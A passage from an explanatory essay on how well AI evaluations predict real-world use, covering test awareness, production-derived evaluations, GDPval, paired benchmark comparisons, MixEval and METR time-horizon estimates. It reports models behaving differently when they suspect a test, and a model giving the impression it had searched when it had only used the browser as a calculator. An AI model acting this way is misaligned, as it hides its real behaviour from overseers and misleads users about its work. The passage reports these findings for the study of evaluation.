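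Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) that about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit contained remarks by the model that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this suspicion, misbehaviour increased in some tests. The 13% figure is only a lower limit on test awareness, since a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

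### Tests from real use

One remedy is to take test inputs from Q. In OpenAI's *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. Because the conversations came from real users, they contain few signs of a test. The researchers found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched for information, a fault nobody had thought to test for.

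Past conversations come from users of an older model, and people may ask a better model for different things. Jones and colleagues note the same limit for small trial releases, which sample real users but cannot show how use will change over time. Replaying a conversation is also harder when the model acts on the world, because researchers have to simulate the results of its actions, and the simulation may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

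Another approach is to have professionals write tasks from their own work. OpenAI's GDPval does this, keeps the tasks private and has trained reviewers judge the results as a whole. Private tasks reduce memorisation and human judgement avoids overly strict tests, but both are expensive, and the tasks are still only the ones their authors chose.

### What benchmarks still predict

Benchmarks can show which of two models is better even when neither score gives the error rate in use. If both models answer the same questions, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, and much of the effect cancels in the difference. When the scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, analysing the differences question by question halves the variance of the comparison. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of only a third, but his own formula gives a half.)

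There is also evidence that benchmark rankings carry over to real users. *MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) collected questions that people had asked on the web and matched them with similar items from existing benchmarks. Like reweighting, this makes the test reflect how common each subject is in use. The models' ranking on the selected items correlated at 0.96 with their ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users ask their own questions and vote for the better of two answers. This correlation, like the linear relation between accuracy on old and new image sets, is an observed pattern without a guarantee. The votes also measure which answer people prefer, which is not always the one that helps them most.

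Trends in benchmark performance carry over to other fields better than performance levels do. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in several fields, but the horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. In its January note, METR therefore expressed more confidence in the long-run growth rate than in any model's exact horizon.

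Models' performance is hardest to predict on work that nobody can score automatically. Developers train models extensively on automatically scored tasks, so benchmarks of such tasks may resemble the training more than the work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is growing.

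The same doubt applies to measurements inside AI companies. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index behind this estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and could overstate the real improvement. METR explained in its January note that converting a time horizon into hours saved would also require measuring how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the model and checking its work.
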